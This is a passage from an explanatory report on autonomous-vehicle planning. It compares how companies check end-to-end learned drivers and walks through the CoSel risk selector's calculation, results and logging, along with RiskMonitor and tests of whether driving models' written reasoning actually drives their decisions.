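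Record-keeping duties are more concrete, but they don't necessarily cover the reasons for a decision. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, requires a recorder that logs events such as switching the system on, asking the driver to take over and starting an emergency maneuver. The 2026 UN texts require a safety case, but a manufacturer could support it with test results without making its planner readable.

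In Tempe, a basic event log would have left out the most important evidence, the classifications and predicted paths. These came from Uber's own records, which the company gave to investigators. The Volvo's factory-installed recorders stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data, mostly about the car's movements, and the module for its driver-assistance systems recorded nothing because those systems were off.

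A regulator who wants such evidence after every serious crash would have to require it. For a risk-bounded car, the record would include the probabilities the planner received from perception and intention recognition, the calculated risk of the chosen plan and its main alternatives, and the risk limit in force at the time. A company whose car runs on a single network could supply only the sensor data, the chosen path and a copy of the software for replay. The rule would also influence which designs companies build.

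## Adding an inspectable risk check to a learned driver

Several leading developers now train a neural network to turn sensor data into a planned path. Most of them also describe a second system that checks or supplements the network. The research system CoSel is an example of a check that people can read.

### How an end-to-end driver learns

Training usually begins with imitation. Developers record what a car's cameras saw and what its human driver did next, then adjust the network until its output resembles the driver's actions. In the talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, says that thirty seconds of video from a car's seven or eight cameras can come to two billion tokens (small units of data), which the network reduces to about two, the next steering and acceleration commands. According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end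 AI is the future of self-driving*, Tesla's fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, and the company selects the most useful scenes for training.

Tesla used to have separate modules, which were easier to debug. Elluswamy explains why Tesla moved away from them with the example of a puddle on a two-way road. A driver who can see that the oncoming lane is empty steers around the puddle, but a programmer would struggle to specify how bad driving through a puddle is compared with entering that lane. A network can learn the trade-off from people. He also argues that the connection between perception and planning loses information, and that passing uncertainty through the whole system is very hard. Khonji and colleagues wanted to solve the same problem by having the modules exchange probabilities.

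Wayve, a British company that sells driving software to carmakers, also has a commercial reason. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that building a separate network for each application would overload the company, so it spreads the cost over one general network.

A network trained by imitation can achieve a low average error by continuing at its present speed, which is a safety problem. Li and colleagues, who built CoSel, point out that a recording gives the network only one path to copy at each moment, and that drivers rarely change what they are doing because a light turns green or a pedestrian steps out. Developers now add training in simulation, where the network's actions affect what happens next. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes rewarding and penalizing the company's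 driving system in a simulator. Tesla has a network that generates video for all eight cameras in response to the car's actions, so engineers can rerun an old failure with new software.

### What the companies build

Waymo's and Tesla's driving systems are more alike than the companies' public arguments suggest. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that Waymo, like Tesla, trains the model in its commercial cars end to end. But Waymo's model produces readable descriptions of objects and road layout alongside the path, and a separate program in the car checks the path.

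Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects "pure" end-to-end driving because it is hard to understand how such a system makes decisions. It calls a separate validation layer "non-negotiable". This layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, but it is itself built with AI techniques such as reinforcement learning, so an independent check can also be hard to understand. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that the check is needed because even the best AI models hallucinate and a car has no refresh button (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

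Tesla's network can also output objects, traffic lights and a 3D model of the scene, which engineers use for debugging. Elluswamy says that only the control commands matter for driving and that everything else is auxiliary. In the version for private owners, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the driver is the final check and must actively supervise the system. Tesla advertises seven times fewer collisions with the system on, but that figure covers the software and the driver together, so it doesn't show how the network would do alone. Tesla also runs robotaxis in Austin without a safety driver, according to a profile accompanying *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026).

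Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate AI models for sensing, planning and acting, along with the company's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules, which are not trained. Mobileye's *Driving the physical AI evolution* lists a "learned driving policy" beside its mathematical safety models, so the planner uses learning too.

Nvidia runs two complete systems in parallel, a safety-certified perception and planning system and an end-to-end one that uses its Alpamayo model. Each system proposes a path and an arbitration layer chooses between them, according to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report on a September summit.

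| Company | What produces the path | What checks or supplements it |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | A network trained end to end, with readable objects and road layout | A separate, AI-based validation layer |
| Tesla | One network from cameras to controls | The human driver, in privately owned cars |
| Wayve | One end-to-end network, adapted to each carmaker | Carmakers' own systems; Nissan's prototypes add its Ground Truth Perception |
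| Mobileye | Separate modules, including learned ones | Fixed safety rules and overlapping sensors |
| Nvidia | An end-to-end network and a conventional system in parallel | An arbitration layer |

The Nissan entry comes from Auto.cz's *Jedna AI má řídit Fiat, Maserati i Nissan*, which also reports that Stellantis plans its first production car with Wayve's software for 2028. GM's *Compound AI* describes the whole industry as moving in this direction, keeping learned drivers but adding structure back where it matters most. These are the companies' own accounts of products they want to sell. A company's crash record also covers the network and its check together, so it doesn't show how much the check contributes.

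### Rules and learning in simulation

In 2023, a largely rule-based planner won a competition on nuPlan, a benchmark that simulates traffic from recorded city driving. The planner generated a few paths along its lane, simulated each one and chose the best using hand-written scoring rules. Learned planners predicted the recorded human path more accurately but drove worse when they controlled the car. Elluswamy similarly warns that Tesla's networks can get excellent results on recordings that don't carry over to the road.

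Learned planners have since caught up on that benchmark, partly by adopting the winner's method of scoring many candidate paths and following the best one. Li and colleagues describe a growing family of networks that do this scoring, which older planners did with hand-written cost functions.

Simple rules can improve a learned driver. Li and colleagues ran CoSel's learned planner twice through 53 simulated scenarios, and the car was at fault in eight of them in one run and seven in the other. Adding a hand-written rule that braked for pedestrians and cyclists, assuming that each kept the same speed and direction, cut those counts to four and three. Adding detections from roadside sensors as well cut them to three and zero. The rule also slowed the car when there was no conflict, raising the average trip from 30.7 to 33.3 seconds.

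On MDrive, a benchmark with several connected cars, a system in which cars negotiate through a language model succeeded in 68.1% of scenarios. Its rule-based variant succeeded in 67.3%, so the language model raised the success rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

### How CoSel checks a path

CoSel leaves the learned planner unchanged and decides which of its proposals the car follows. It repeats four steps every fifth of a second:

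1. The planner, a network that receives only the car's own sensor data, proposes combinations of paths and speeds and marks its first choice. The list always includes stopping.
2. A second network, the predictor, combines detections from the car, roadside sensors and connected vehicles. It gives each agent an existence probability and six possible futures over the next four seconds, each with its own probability.
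3. A selector with no learned parameters compares every candidate with every future and calculates the probability that the candidate avoids a collision.
4. The selector runs the candidate closest to the planner's choice that stays within the risk budget. If the planner's choice passes, the car normally follows it.

The calculation in the third step is

$$P_c=\prod_{i}\Big[(1-e_i)+e_i\sum_{m}w_{im}\,s_c(i,m)\Big]$$

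Here e_i is the probability that agent i exists and w_im is the probability of its future m. The term s_c(i,m) is 1 if candidate c avoids a collision in that future and 0 otherwise. Each agent contributes one factor, regardless of which sensor reported it.

Suppose the planner proposes keeping the car's current speed past a parked van. A roadside sensor reports a cyclist behind the van, with a 90% probability of existing and, if so, a 50% probability of riding into the car's path. The cyclist's factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. An oncoming car that might drift across the center line has a factor of 0.905. The product is about 0.50, so the calculated risk is about 50%, above CoSel's budget of 30%. Driving the same path more slowly avoids the cyclist in every future and leaves a risk of 9.5%, so the selector chooses the slower speed.

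The system treats walking pedestrians more cautiously by including a safety margin in its probabilistic check. It assumes that each one exists and will keep walking at the observed speed, and it rules out any candidate that crosses the pedestrian's path at the wrong time, regardless of the predictor's probabilities.

If no candidate meets the budget, the selector accepts one from which the car could still brake safely after 0.4 seconds. If there is none, it takes the slowest candidate. When the researchers removed the option to continue and brake later, the car got stuck or ran out of time on 30 of 85 test routes instead of 18.

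### What the check adds

Li and colleagues tested CoSel on those 85 simulated routes. The driving score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions. The team also staged 72 short scenarios, many with a pedestrian stepping out from behind a kiosk or truck. In a second version, they erased all pedestrians from the car's camera images and laser data, so only the roadside sensors could detect them. CoDriving, the comparison system, feeds roadside data directly into its learned planner.

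| System | Driving score | Scenarios with a collision (of 72) | The same, with pedestrians hidden from the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSel's planner alone | 57.6 | not reported | 50 |
| With selection on the car's own detections | 62.9 | not reported | 51 |
| With roadside detections added | 70.7 | 17 | 19 |
| CoDriving | 59.1 | 19 | 32 |

The check in the second row relies on the car's own sensors. It improved ordinary driving but didn't help when the car could not detect the pedestrians, and any check that relies on those sensors has the same limit. With roadside detections, hiding the pedestrians from the car led to only two more collisions.

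The gain from roadside detections on the 85 routes is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers ran each system once, and the 95% confidence interval for the 7.8-point improvement runs from 0.3 to 15.5. The routes are full of staged hazards, and CoSel still hit pedestrians 3.04 times per kilometer. TCP, a learned driver without roadside data, hit them 2.71 times per kilometer, but it got stuck or ran out of time on 41 routes.

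A stricter budget would have prevented few of these collisions. In 27 of CoSel's 31 collisions with other road users, the planner's choice had exceeded the budget during the last three seconds before impact, so the selector had acted. In the other four, the calculated risk stayed within the budget, and in three of those the car drove into a pedestrian. Many of the 31 collisions may have been unavoidable for the car, because in 19 of them another road user hit it from behind or while it was stopped.

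An outside check also depends on which candidates the planner passes to it. An earlier version used another network, trained to spot dangerous candidates. It spotted them accurately on recordings but could have prevented only one of 19 simulated collisions with pedestrians. In the other 18, the planner had discarded every safe speed before passing the list to the check. CoSel therefore takes its candidates from an earlier stage of the planner's scoring.

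The training recordings gave the planner no clear examples from which to learn to use the roadside data. The expert driver braked for someone on 7,158 occasions, but never for a road user ahead whom only the roadside sensors could see, apart from momentary flickers. When the researchers trained an add-on to feed the roadside data into the planner, the planner behaved the same whether they had trained the add-on on real roadside detections or on shuffled ones.

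The selector also works with other learned drivers. It raised the score of SparseDriveV2, which CoSel's own planner is based on, by 9.2 points (interval 2.0 to 17.0) on 45 routes from another benchmark. Li and colleagues have tested all of this only in simulation, with radio messages that always arrive on time.

### Tracing an intervention

Because the calculation multiplies one factor per agent, the log can show which agent lowered the probability most and which sensor reported it. In the example with the parked van, the log would list the cyclist, with a factor of 0.55, and the roadside sensor. An investigator could then check that sensor's recording to see whether there was a cyclist.

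The log can be misleading when several small risks combine. If three cars each have a factor of 0.85, the product is 0.61 and the risk is 39%, even though no single car would exceed the budget alone. The log would still list one of them first. Li and colleagues describe that entry as the largest contributor and "not a causal attribution".

They also checked whether the roadside warnings were justified. In 303 episodes, agents reported only from the roadside raised the risk of the planner's choice above the budget. In 73% of these episodes, the car's own sensors confirmed the conflict within six seconds, typically after 1.4 seconds. The remaining 27% may include false alarms and hazards that stayed hidden or disappeared once the car slowed.

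The log records why the selector rejected a path, but not why the planner proposed it or how the predictor, another neural network, calculated its probabilities. Those probabilities can be badly wrong, as shown by the collisions on paths with a calculated risk of zero.

### Reading risk from inside the network

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents another approach, a small network called RiskMonitor that estimates collision risk from the internal values an end-to-end planner uses to produce its forecasts and path. Training penalizes planners of this kind when their path overlaps with another road user. RiskMonitor learns to predict whether a given path would receive that penalty, without changing the planner.

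In a simulator that stages dangerous encounters, the car braked to a standstill whenever the monitor's risk estimate was high, which cut the collision rate of a planner called UniAD from 63.9% to 23.7%. This monitor used both the internal numbers and the distances between the planned path and the predicted paths of other road users. A version that used only the internal numbers cut the rate to 26.5%, so the distances, which a person can read, added information.

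A much larger share of the monitor's alarms would be false in ordinary traffic. In the staged encounters, about half of the samples led to a collision. At a setting that caught half of those collisions, 95% of the alarms were correct, and about 2.7% of safe samples triggered a false alarm. If only one sample in 1,000 led to a collision, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 2% of the alarms would be correct. In tests of four planners on recordings of real driving, between 46.5% and 63.1% of the alarms were correct at the same setting.

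RiskMonitor needs no roadside equipment and could give a car driven by a single neural network some warning of its own mistakes. But the risk estimate comes from a second neural network, so an investigator would have trouble finding out why it was high. A policymaker could set a limit on the estimate only after someone had shown that RiskMonitor's estimates match observed collision rates.

### Drivers that write out their reasoning

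Some newer driving models produce text as well as a path. Elluswamy says that engineers can ask Tesla's network in plain language why it made a decision, and that it can reason at length before acting when time allows. Nikkei Business reports that Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August 2026, explains its decisions in words. It has 34 billion parameters, and Nvidia shrinks it to about two billion for use in a car. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the Alpamayo models break an unfamiliar situation into smaller steps, consider several actions and select the safest.

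Such text is easier to read than a table of probabilities, and it can include things a collision check leaves out, such as a police officer's hand signals. However, the same network produces both the text and the path, and one need not cause the other. The network might output "slowing for a cyclist" when the car would have slowed anyway because of its speed and route.

Researchers can test this by removing the reasoning and seeing whether the path changes. A 2025 experiment did so with DriveMind, a set of driving questions, on several models trained to reason before planning. Removing the written reasoning had little effect on how well they planned, but removing information about the car's own motion and route made their planning much worse. In those models, the text was mostly a by-product of the decision. The result may not hold for newer models such as Alpamayo 2 Super, but a developer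 who offers written reasoning as evidence should run the same test.

A selector like CoSel's avoids this problem because its probabilities determine which path the car follows, so a large enough change in the cyclist's factor changes the choice. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* pairs Alpamayo with "independent safety checks", which can reject a dangerous path however convincing its explanation is.
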